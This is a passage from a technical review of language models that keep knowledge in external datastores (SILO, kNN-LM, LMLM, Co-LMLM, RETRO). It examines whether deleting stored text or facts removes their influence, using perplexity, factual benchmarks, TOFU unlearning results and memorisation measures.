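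The last column below shows how much of the difference between SILO's weights and Pythia disappeared when kNN-LM was added.

| Test text | kNN-LM store (millions of tokens) | Weights alone | With in-context retrieval | With kNN-LM | Pythia, no store | Gap closed by kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 1,024 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Medical grant abstracts | 72 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% |
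| Wikipedia | 1,024 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 382 | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books3 | 1,024 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Enron emails | 45 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,024 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Clinical notes | 520 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| Average | | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% |

The 91% comes from the averages in the bottom row:

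(19.0 − 12.0) / (19.0 − 11.3) = 7.0 / 7.7 ≈ 0.91

The same calculation for in-context retrieval gives 27%.

On clinical notes, kNN-LM improved perplexity by more than twice the original gap between SILO and Pythia. In the average, this offsets the weaker result on books, where kNN-LM closed only 28% of the gap. Not counting improvements beyond Pythia's level, the datastores closed about 72% of the eight gaps combined. SILO still trailed Pythia in four of the eight domains.

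These differences probably depend more on repetition within a collection than on the size of the store. Emails repeat names and signatures, whereas one novel has little wording in common with another. In one of the paper's examples, a test article about a wrestling programme and a stored article quote the same remark, so the store supplies the next word of the quotation. Size does not explain the differences, because the email store was the smallest and the Books3 store was at the researchers' limit of 1,024 million tokens.

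If repetition is the reason, a news store helps most when several outlets have published nearly the same story. That is also when deleting one outlet's article changes the answer least, as in the Geneva example.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

kNN-LM uses one network as both encoder and language model, and that network could fail in either role on unfamiliar text. Min and colleagues tested the roles separately by replacing the network with Pythia in one role at a time, using datastores of about 205 million tokens.

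Replacing the language model improved perplexity considerably, while replacing the encoder made little difference. A network trained mostly on code and court decisions could therefore still match similar passages of news or email, even though it predicted such text poorly.

This helps explain the weaker results for in-context retrieval. The language model has to process an unfamiliar kind of passage and predict what follows from it, while kNN-LM takes the next token straight from the store. The company's question-answering assistant uses in-context retrieval, so the 27% figure is more relevant to it than the 91% figure.

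Min and colleagues suggest that larger stores might close the rest of the gap, because perplexity fell steadily as the stores grew. Their figures make this doubtful, at least for Wikipedia. SILO's perplexity on validation text fell from 16.8 with 51 million stored tokens to 14.2 with 1,024 million, or about 0.6 for each doubling. The Wikipedia section of the Pile has 12 billion tokens, about three and a half doublings more. If the trend continued, storing all of it would lower SILO's perplexity to roughly 12, still above Pythia's 9.0. Any further improvement would have to come from other text or a better language model.

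Larger datastores make kNN-LM even slower. With 1,024 million tokens in the datastore and the search limited to four clusters, it processed only 27 tokens per second. Searching one cluster increased the speed to 71 tokens per second but also raised perplexity from 14.2 to 14.6.

### How far the comparison with Pythia goes

Comparing SILO with a model that has no datastore is reasonable if the question is whether a datastore can replace training on restricted text. But a developer willing to train on restricted text can also add a datastore, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that Pythia with kNN-LM outperforms SILO.

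The SILO paper's appendix reports perplexity on validation text with and without in-context retrieval. Adding a datastore lowered Pythia's perplexity from 10.9 to 8.2 on news and from 7.6 to 6.3 on emails. It lowered SILO's from 21.3 to 14.8 on news and from 14.3 to 11.1 on emails. The gap between the two models therefore narrowed from 10.4 to 6.6 on news and from 6.7 to 4.8 on emails, so well over half of it remained when both had a datastore.

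Pythia was at a disadvantage in two of the three domains where SILO clearly beat it, news and clinical notes. Its training data, the Pile, has no separate news section and does not include MIMIC-III, the collection of clinical notes. Pythia had therefore trained only on similar text for these domains, while SILO's datastores came from the same collections as the test passages.

The separate stores also made the search easier. A company's assistant may have to search news, emails and manuals together, without being told which collection holds the answer. Min and colleagues left testing a single combined store to future work.

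Perplexity is also an indirect measure of usefulness, because it counts every token, including punctuation and stock phrases. Min and colleagues therefore also tested the models on ten classification tasks. kNN-LM raised SILO's average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for Pythia without a store. The results varied here too. SILO with a store beat Pythia on news topics (79.5% to 71.2%) but lost on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (67.9% to 80.4%).

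Six of the ten tasks asked whether a review was positive or negative, and for five of those the datastore was a set of film reviews with 8 million tokens. The kNN-LM runs also counted more words as matches for each label, such as words of praise besides "great", so part of the improvement may come from the scoring. None of the tasks asked for a fact from a stored document, such as the name of a surgeon whom a hospital suspended.

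### Withdrawing the Harry Potter books

Min and colleagues also simulated withdrawing the seven Harry Potter novels from the datastore. They tested SILO on one novel at a time, with two versions of a Books3 store. One version contained the other six novels but not the one being tested, and the other contained none of the seven.

Average perplexity over the seven novels was 17.4 with the weights alone, 12.9 with the store that included the other six, and 16.5 with the store that had no Harry Potter. The related novels accounted for 3.6 of the 4.5 points by which the full store lowered perplexity. For example, when a passage in the sixth novel mentioned a mass breakout and the next word was "Azkaban", the name of the prison, the system found a sentence from the fourth novel in which a character recalls being sent there. Pythia, which had trained on the Pile's book collection, scored 10.1.

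The result is what we would expect if removing text from the store works and the weights hold little of that text. But the researchers compared two stores without deleting entries from a working index. They also tested only how well the system predicted the novels, not how it answered questions about them. A model that never trained on the novels may still be able to identify Harry Potter from training on Hacker News discussions.

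Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO can still copy stored text word for word and that an operator may still need permission to store it, although they argue that the option to withdraw text would strengthen a fair-use defence. They also warn that a model trained largely on old books may reproduce more racial bias.

### Larger openly licensed corpora

Since SILO, researchers have collected much more text with open licences. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues released in June 2025, has 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, compared with 0.85 terabytes in the Open License Corpus. It includes text whose licences require attribution, so it corresponds to all three of SILO's tiers combined.

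They also checked sources for "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. They left out several collections for this reason, including a set of Hacker News comments. They still caution that some mislabelled text may remain, and that a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book.

Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training identical models of 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each and averaging their scores on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The average was 37.3% for the Open License Corpus, 39.6% for the Pile, 40.8% for their filtered version of the Common Pile, and 43.7% for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages. On these benchmarks, a model trained on openly licensed text can now outperform one trained on the Pile, as SILO's baseline was, without using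 a datastore. It still scores lower than a model trained on the best web text.

They then trained two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares Comma with models trained on unlicensed text. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Average of 11 benchmarks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
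|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, first version | 1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 |
| Comma, second version | 2 | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

Comma is competitive with models from 2023 and 2024 that had the same training budget. It does well on exam questions and code but poorly on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues link the poor HellaSwag result to a shortage of blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports in its training data. Qwen3, a stronger model from 2025, trained on 18 times as many tokens as the second version of Comma.

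Developers who use only open text can't easily match that amount. Kandpal and colleagues reached 2 trillion tokens by repeating their data, some of it 16 times. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents another open collection, which has 2 trillion tokens in many languages, and says it is large enough only for small models. According to Kandpal and colleagues, that collection lacks full licence information for some documents and draws on a source known for inaccurate licence data.

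The kinds of text that SILO's weights covered worst are still scarce in Comma's training data. News makes up about 0.04% of the main training mix, even after six repetitions, and most of the public-domain books date from before 1929. Kandpal and colleagues did not measure perplexity on current news, recent books or private emails, so their results don't show how far Comma would fall behind on such text. Comma would need a datastore in any case to answer questions about a particular restricted article.

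### SILO's split at a larger scale

It is unclear whether SILO's results hold for larger models. In their 2025 review, Min and colleagues repeat the claim that the design matches models trained on full web collections. But they write that current datastores hold at most a few billion words, often from a single domain such as Wikipedia, and that nobody has yet solved fast search over trillions of vectors.

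Later projects have used parts of this design. Kandpal and colleagues trained much stronger models on open text but tested them without a datastore. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained two Pleias-RAG models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, on artificial examples of searching for passages and quoting them. On benchmarks whose questions require facts from several documents, the two models beat others with fewer than 4 billion parameters and were competitive with some that had 7 or 8 billion.

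This suggests that SILO gained only modestly from in-context retrieval partly because Min and colleagues had not trained the model to use retrieved passages. But the passages in the Pleias-RAG training examples imitated open sources from *Common Corpus*, so the experiment did not separate open text in the weights from restricted text in a datastore.

Researchers could run a direct test at a larger scale by giving Comma and Llama 2 the same datastore of restricted news and books, then asking both models about the documents before and after deleting them from the datastore.

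## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorising them

Min and colleagues kept restricted text out of SILO's weights document by document. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) instead separate facts from wording within each sentence. They train a model on the wording and store the facts in a database. To state one of these facts, the model queries the database and copies the answer. They call this a limited-memory language model, or LMLM. An earlier version of the paper (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) was titled *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

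With such a model, the company in the earlier example could delete a single fact, such as where the surgeon trained, and keep the rest of the article. But the model trains on the sentences that state the fact, so the deletion works only if training kept the fact out of the weights.

### Building the database

Zhao and colleagues record each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769.

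Marking the facts in billions of words by hand was impractical, so the researchers trained a model to do it. OpenAI's GPT-4o first annotated a sample of passages. A second model then scored the queries, and the researchers discarded the 10% it predicted least well. GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of the discarded queries relied on later text that a language model writing from left to right would not yet have. Finally, the researchers trained an annotator with 8 billion weights on 2,000 passages and ran it over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

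This produced a database of 54.6 million triples. The annotator had no fixed list of relations, and the database contains 8.5 million different ones, about one for every six triples. The same fact may therefore appear under several relation names, so an operator who deletes the surgeon's "Place of Training" could overlook his "Medical School".

### Which tokens the model trains on

The annotator inserts each lookup just before the fact, so the training text contains the value twice, once as the database's answer and once in the original sentence.

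| Part of the training text | Content | Does the model train to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Marker that opens the lookup | | Yes |
| Entity | Napoleon | Yes |
| Separator | | Yes |
| Relation | Birth Date | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | | Yes |
| Returned value | August 15, 1769 | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | | No |
| Original sentence | August 15, 1769. | Yes |

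Training normally minimises the loss, which adds up −log p for every token. Zhao and colleagues multiply each term by a number m_t:

L(θ) = −Σ m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here θ stands for the weights, and m_t is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker and 1 for all other tokens. The model still reads the returned value as part of its input, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict it.

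The date in the original sentence still counts toward the training loss, but it should change the weights little, because the model can copy it from the lookup a few tokens earlier. Suppose the model would give "1769" a probability of 0.001 without the lookup and 0.98 with it. The correction that training applies to the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so the lookup reduces it from 0.999 to 0.02, about a fiftieth of its size. The corrections are larger early in training, before the model has learned to copy.

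The model is also trained to predict the entity and relation, because it has to learn to write queries. A query can reveal information even without its answer. If the database holds (the surgeon, Suspended By) → the hospital, training stores the surgeon and "Suspended By" in the weights, which is enough to disclose that someone suspended him.

As a check, the researchers trained one model with the usual loss and another with the masked loss on the same invented biographies. The first model's error on the returned values fell quickly, while the second's stayed high. The masked model had therefore not learned to predict the values inside the lookups, but the test does not cover what the model might reveal in other contexts.

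### A lookup at run time

To look up a fact, the model generates a marker that opens the lookup, then an entity and a relation. A small public encoder turns this query into an embedding, and the system searches for the stored triple whose embedding is most similar. This fuzzy search can match the query (Napoleon, Birthday) to the entry (Napoleon, Birth Date). The system inserts the triple's value, and the model continues its sentence. If the best match has a similarity below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the system returns "unknown" instead.

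Fuzzy matching makes deletions less predictable. Once an operator has deleted the surgeon's place of training, the closest remaining entry could be the same fact under another name, or the place where a different surgeon trained. If either scores above 0.6, the system returns it. If nothing does, the system returns "unknown", but Zhao and colleagues had not trained the model to respond to that, so it may write a plausible city.

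### Results against larger models

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs with 124 million to 382 million weights. For each, they trained a matching model on the same Wikipedia text without lookups. They compared these models with larger public ones on three tests of factual knowledge.

In FactScore, a model writes short biographies, and a grading system calculates the percentage of their claims that a reference source supports. In T-REx, the model completes statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ...". Under exact match, the right answer can appear anywhere in the first five words, while Precision@1 requires the first token to be right. PopQA contains questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages few people read. The Precision@1 column comes from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 version, the only one that reports it.

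| Model | FactScore | T-REx, exact match | T-REx, Precision@1 | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without lookups, 382M | 14.0 | 52.0 | 34.5 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 50.8 |
| Pythia, 1B | 21.1 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 | 60.6 | 29.4 |

The 2026 paper claims that the 382M model matches the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, which has about eighteen times as many weights. It comes within 2.4 points of Llama on FactScore and exact match, and scores far higher on PopQA. On Precision@1, however, it trails Llama by almost 10 points and does no better than its same-size counterpart.

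The test conditions also favoured LMLM. Its database covered Wikipedia, the source of the T-REx statements, while the larger models answered from their weights. The researchers also forced a lookup at the missing word in T-REx and raised the probability of the lookup markers in the biographies. The results therefore show that a database can substitute for a lot of memorised knowledge when the model consults it, but they are weaker evidence of how often the model would consult it unprompted.

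Looking facts up instead of memorising them did not make the models worse at ordinary language. When the models wrote their own queries, their perplexity on Wikipedia averaged 1.98 points lower than that of their twins. On five multiple-choice tests of language understanding and common sense, the 382M model averaged 37.8% and its twin 37.7%. Random guessing would score 30.7%, however, so the tests had little room to show a decline, and Zhao and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from models this small.

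Another experiment with the 176M model kept some facts in the weights and moved out only those that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn. Moving half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1 to 26.1, and moving the rest raised it to 30.6. A developer who cares only about accuracy could leave many easy facts in the training text. That would be a mistake if facts may need to be withdrawn later, because an easy fact may be just as private as a hard one.

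The lookups add computation and slow the model down. Training the 382M model took 1.7 times as much computation as training its twin. Annotating the corpus took another 1.5 times the twin's training computation, bringing the total to more than three times, although a developer has to annotate a corpus only once. The finished model took 21 milliseconds per token, compared with 9.5 for the twin.

### The comparison with ordinary retrieval

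An operator could get some of the same benefits from in-context retrieval, without special training. Zhao and colleagues tested this by using BM25 to find the four best-matching Wikipedia passages and placing them before the prompt.

| Model, 355M weights | FactScore | T-REx, exact match | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| The same GPT-2 with retrieval | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
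| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

Ordinary retrieval scored clearly higher on T-REx, probably because a retrieved passage often contained the exact sentence the model had to complete. LMLM scored higher on the other two tests.

The baseline was OpenAI's published GPT-2 rather than the Wikipedia-trained twin, and the two were trained on different text. The 2025 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper labels the baseline "Standard", their name for the twin, but the figures are from OpenAI's model. Before any retrieval, the twin scored 44.9 on T-REx and OpenAI's model scored 28.4. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of the lookups with the effect of the training text. It also used a small model that had not been trained to read retrieved passages, and the researchers expect retrieval to do better with larger models tuned to follow instructions.

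### The TOFU test of unlearning

Zhao and colleagues tested whether deleting entries makes the model forget, using TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark's training data. The task is to forget 5% of the questions and keep the rest, so the target is the retain model, a model trained only on the other 95%. TOFU thus applies the retraining standard described earlier to a model's answers rather than its weights.

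It reports two results, model utility and forget quality. Model utility averages several measures of answer quality on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with the retain model on the forgotten questions. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models behaved alike. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that they behave differently, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as successful forgetting.

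A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the models, but it does not prove that they are the same. A model with a p-value of 0.7 has not necessarily forgotten more than one with 0.2.

For LMLM, the researchers used GPT-4o to annotate all 4,000 TOFU question-answer pairs and filled the database from the annotations. They trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on annotated Wikipedia text to teach it to use lookups, then on the annotated TOFU data. To make the model unlearn facts, they deleted the matching database entries without changing the weights. They compared this with methods that change the weights, chiefly negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model away from the unwanted answers.

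| Model or method | Model utility | Forget quality (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.0000000000001 |
| Retain model | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.58 | Practically 0 |
| LMLM after deletion, 1B | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM after deletion, 382M | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Both NPO and deletion pass the test of forgetting, but NPO reduced the ordinary model's utility from 0.60 to 0.45, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that deletion did not reduce LMLM's utility. Deletion also requires no further training and no access to the data that the model should keep.

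The utility scores are not strictly comparable, because two of the three underlying measures use the probability of the correct answer, which the researchers calculated for LMLM on text with lookups. The 382M model, trained with lookups from the start, scored slightly below NPO, though it is also a smaller model.

The test was an easy case for deletion in other ways too. GPT-4o, rather than the smaller annotator, marked the facts, and the researchers assumed that the database represented all of them. They also knew exactly which entries to delete, whereas a company removing the surgeon's suspension from 54.6 million triples would first have to find every entry that contains or implies it.

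In a related test, Zhao and colleagues changed facts instead of deleting them. Each question required several facts, so the model had to look up one altered fact and use it to find the next. The 382M model gave the updated answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best method in an earlier study, which used a 7B model. But the benchmark supplied a complete and correct database, so this result is close to the best LMLM could do.

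### Queries without words

An LMLM can look up only what fits into an entity, a relation and a value, and it has to phrase the query much as the annotator did. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes both restrictions. The model writes only a marker where a fact should begin. Its last layer's vector for this marker becomes the query, and the value can be any short piece of text. "Co" stands for "continuous query", since the query is a list of numbers instead of words.

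The annotator now marks the fact in the text and a second program writes a question that the fact answers, such as "Where did the surgeon train?" Training brings the marker's vector close to the vector of its question and pushes it away from other questions. For a batch of B facts with marker vectors f_i and question vectors q_i, the added loss for fact i is

−log [ exp(f_i · q_i / τ) / Σ exp(f_i · q_k / τ) ], summed over all k from 1 to B

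where τ is set to 0.07. Feldman and colleagues average this with the same calculation in the other direction, from question to marker, and add a quarter of the result to the masked loss.

After training, the store is built much as in kNN-LM, by running the model over the corpus again, but a key and a value are saved only where a fact is marked. As in the original kNN-LM, the keys come from a model that was trained on the stored text, so deleting entries alone cannot remove that text's influence. Each entry records its source document, though, which would help an operator find everything taken from a withdrawn article.

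Reading a query from the model's last layer also took only 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a variant that wrote its questions out in words.

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on Wikipedia. They trained another 360M model on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, with some Wikipedia added at the end. The Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that includes the web pages has 2.2 billion. For comparison, they also rebuilt LMLM with a better annotator. The table shows the 360M models with the Wikipedia store. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are collections of factual questions.

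| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia twin without lookups | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Rebuilt LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| The same with retrieval off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Web-text twin without lookups | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM, web text | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
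| The same with retrieval off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The FactScore results can't be compared with those in the earlier table, because Feldman and colleagues used different people, prompts and grading software. In this table, continuous queries clearly beat written ones except on T-REx.

The paper notes that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 on SimpleQA is in line with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the version of SimpleQA that the paper used is meant to measure what a model knows from its weights, and Co-LMLM could look up any of 240 million stored facts.

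A fairer comparison, missing from the LMLM papers, is with the web-text twin using ordinary retrieval. With retrieval, the twin scored 42.5 on TriviaQA and 86.4 on T-REx, well ahead of Co-LMLM, but only 33.9 on PopQA and 15.3 on SimpleQA. Giving Co-LMLM the retrieved passages as well produced the best or nearly the best score on all four benchmarks. That combination has two stores, so an operator would have to delete a withdrawn fact from both.

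Co-LMLM also passed the TOFU test. Feldman and colleagues added the invented authors to the Wikipedia store, trained the web-text model on the annotated biographies, and then deleted the entries that were to be forgotten. The p-value was above 0.05 and utility did not fall. NPO again reduced the utility of an ordinary model of the same size.

### Switching retrieval off

To test whether the facts had left the weights, Feldman and colleagues prevented the model from generating the lookup markers, so it had to answer without the store. Scores dropped sharply, and they conclude that training had moved factual knowledge out of the weights.

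Much of the factual knowledge had moved out of the weights, but not all. On T-REx, Co-LMLM without its store still reached 59% of its twin's score after training on Wikipedia and 66% after training on web text. The 382M LMLM without its database scored 38.5, which is 74% of its twin's 52.0. Some of these answers are easy to guess from the sentence, so the scores overstate how many specific facts the weights hold.

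On FactScore, by contrast, Co-LMLM without its store scored higher than its twin at both model sizes and with both kinds of training text. Perhaps it wrote vaguer biographies with fewer claims to get wrong, but the paper does not explain the result.

A low score without retrieval doesn't prove that the model lacks the facts either. The model learned to begin a lookup before stating a fact, so blocking the lookup markers forces it to write in a way it wasn't trained to. A different prompt might bring out more facts. Average scores also don't show whether the model still holds a particular fact, so an operator would need to audit it fact by fact.

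If no stored key is similar enough to the query, Co-LMLM answers from its weights. Feldman and colleagues intended this to handle questions that the store doesn't cover, but it also means that a deleted fact can return if the model also memorised it in its weights.

### What the annotator misses

The model can still memorise a fact in its weights if the annotator fails to mark it. Feldman and colleagues estimated how often the annotator misses facts by having Claude Opus 5 check the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles. The annotator had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. At the same rate throughout Wikipedia, a store of 240 million entries would leave out around six million.

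The 2.6% covers only facts the annotator was supposed to mark. The annotator's training examples followed instructions to skip common knowledge, anything a reader could deduce, and minor details nobody would search for. Those rules make sense for building an efficient store, but they also mean that the model trains on minor details by design, and one of those details may be what a person most wants forgotten.

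LMLM can still write a fact it did not look up, even beside one it did. Zhao and colleagues print a sample of its output, a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, that contains a lookup for the club he joined. The database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model then wrote "July 30, 2015", a date that did not come from the lookup, so anyone checking the database for its source would find nothing to delete.

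LMLM and Co-LMLM also handle only short, separate facts. They don't cover a recipe for a dangerous substance, which is a sequence of steps, or the wording of an article, which is mainly what a publisher owns. Both train on all the text around the marked facts, so the wording can enter the weights as it does in an ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues say that extending the method beyond facts about entities remains difficult, partly because an annotator that writes freer questions and answers may invent facts.

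The experiments are small by current standards. No model trained from scratch in these papers has more than 382 million weights. Most of the tests cover Wikipedia-style facts, and Feldman and colleagues leave scaling laws for external knowledge to future work. It is an open question whether a model with hundreds of billions of weights would memorise more from the unmarked text.

As with RETRO, a developer could avoid some of these problems by training on permissively licensed text and adding the restricted articles to the store after training. For Co-LMLM, this requires annotating the articles and running the model over them once. Any facts the annotator missed in those articles would then be in neither the store nor the weights. Neither team tested this on restricted documents.

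## What the weights know without the datastore

Co-LMLM takes most of its facts from its store, but when Feldman and colleagues blocked its lookups, it still answered some questions correctly. A model can use its store heavily and still have memorised part of the same content. Reliance is the extent to which a model follows the store rather than its weights when both could supply an answer. Retention is what the model can still produce without the store. Whether a deletion removes a text's influence depends on retention, but several of the experiments below measure reliance.

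Suppose the withdrawn article says that the surgeon trained in Geneva. A tester asks three models where he trained, with the original article in the datastore, with a copy that has "Geneva" changed to "Lyon", and with no datastore.

| Model | True article | Altered article | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the article | Geneva | Lyon | Doesn't know |
| Trained on it, follows passages | Geneva | Lyon | Geneva |
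| Trained on it, follows its memory | Geneva | Geneva | Geneva |

The first two models behave identically when a passage is present. Deleting the article revokes the knowledge for the first model but not the second, and only the last column shows this difference.

A model trained without the article might still guess Geneva. A fair measure of retention therefore compares the tested model with one trained without the article, as the retraining standard does. If the tested model gives "Geneva" a probability of 0.9 without a datastore and the comparison model gives it 0.05, most of the 0.9 comes from the article.

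### RETRO with retrieval switched off

The most direct way to test what the weights retain is to remove the datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues ran RETRO without retrieved text and compared it with ordinary transformers of about the same size trained on the same number of tokens. They mostly measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Like perplexity, it is lower when the predictions are better, but it doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The table shows results for the largest models, which have 7 to 7.5 billion weights.

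| Test | Ordinary transformer | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages (bits per byte) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 (bits per byte) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Summaries of articles (bits per byte) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-103, older Wikipedia articles (perplexity) | 10.65 | 10.40 | 2.22 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (accuracy) | 69% | 70% | 73% |

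Without retrieval, RETRO did at least as well as the ordinary transformer on all five tests. Although it could retrieve from 600 billion tokens during training, its weights seem to have learned as much as they would have without the datastore.

The likely reason is that RETRO's training loss included every token. The retrieved neighbours always came from other documents, so the model still had to learn to predict most of each article itself. By contrast, LMLM's training leaves looked-up values out of the loss, and without its database LMLM scored well below its twin. RETRO was also trained partly without neighbours, because the first 64 tokens of every 2,048-token training text had none.

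This result weakens the same paper's suggestion that deleting text from the store could reduce the privacy problems of retrieval. In RETRO as it was trained, deletion would keep the text out of the model's input, but the weights would still contain about as much knowledge as those of an ordinary transformer. Borgeaud and colleagues also propose training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one text can change the finished model. The weights would then contain no private information, and the store would supply it.

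An operator can't tell from equal averages whether the weights hold a particular text. With retrieval, the largest RETRO model continued the opening lines of *Hamlet* with Shakespeare's text. Without retrieval, it invented a scene in the same style, in which one guard keeps telling the other not to approach him. The weights did not reproduce the play in this sample, but a longer prompt or another attempt might have produced the real lines.

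The paper also describes retrofitting, a method that limits what the weights can learn from a store. The developer takes a finished transformer, freezes its weights, and trains only the added retrieval parts, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model. This took 3% as many training texts as the original training, and the retrofitted model performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

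If retrieval is added to a transformer by training new parts while the original weights stay frozen, switching retrieval off restores the original transformer exactly. If that transformer never trained on restricted text, the operator can withdraw the whole store and know that the model no longer uses anything from it. Withdrawing one article is harder because the added parts may have learned from it during training, and the system still needs those parts to use the remaining entries.

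### How much of RETRO's gain is copying

Retrieval helped far more on some texts than on others. On WikiText-103, it cut perplexity from 10.40 to 2.22, which is about 66% fewer bits per token. On Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised after the researchers built the datastore, it cut bits per token by only 6%.

Much of this difference comes from copying. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the WikiText-103 test articles from their Wikipedia data, but other documents in the collection still contained some of the same passages. To see how much this mattered, they split each test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and found the ten closest passages in the training data for each chunk. They then measured the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of those passages. If the run has s tokens and the chunk has m, the overlap is r = s/m. They recalculated the error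 using only chunks with an overlap of at most α:

bpb(α) = Σ ℓ(C) / Σ N(C), summed over the chunks C with r(C) ≤ α

Here ℓ(C) is the number of bits the model needs for the chunk, and N(C) is the chunk's length in bytes. At α = 12.5%, a 64-token chunk can share at most eight consecutive tokens with its closest passages. RETRO still predicted these chunks better than the ordinary transformer did, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain. But on C4 and WikiText-103, its advantage grew with the overlap. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, which reimplements RETRO, attributes the gains largely to tokens that appear in both the store and the test text.

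The effect of the store's size is also consistent with copying. With 4 billion tokens in the store, the largest model scored 0.78 bits per byte on C4, no better than with retrieval off. It scored 0.75 with 180 billion tokens and 0.66 with the full 1.75 trillion. A larger store is more likely to contain a near-copy of the test text, though it also contains more text that is merely related.

An operator can revoke copying from the store relatively easily by deleting the stored text. But the analysis suggests that the weights also retain some training data. The ordinary transformer, which had no store, also predicted chunks of C4 and WikiText-103 better when they overlapped with training data. Some of those chunks may be stock phrases that any model would predict well, but the rest of the advantage must come from what the weights learned.

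### Replacing the answer with a false one

Testers can also leave retrieval on and change the retrieved passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with one retrieved passage per question. For questions that a model answered correctly, they then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

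They summarised such results as a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 48 and something else to 32, the ratio is 20/68, or about 29%. The 32 other answers don't count.

The middle column shows the ratio after ordinary training. The last column shows the ratio for a model that the researchers also trained on altered passages, with the false name as the correct answer.

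| Questions | Ordinary training (%) | With altered passages added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5 | 2.6 |
| New, but the answer occurs in the training set | 27.1 | 1.9 |
| New, and the answer does not occur there | 1.5 | 0.0 |
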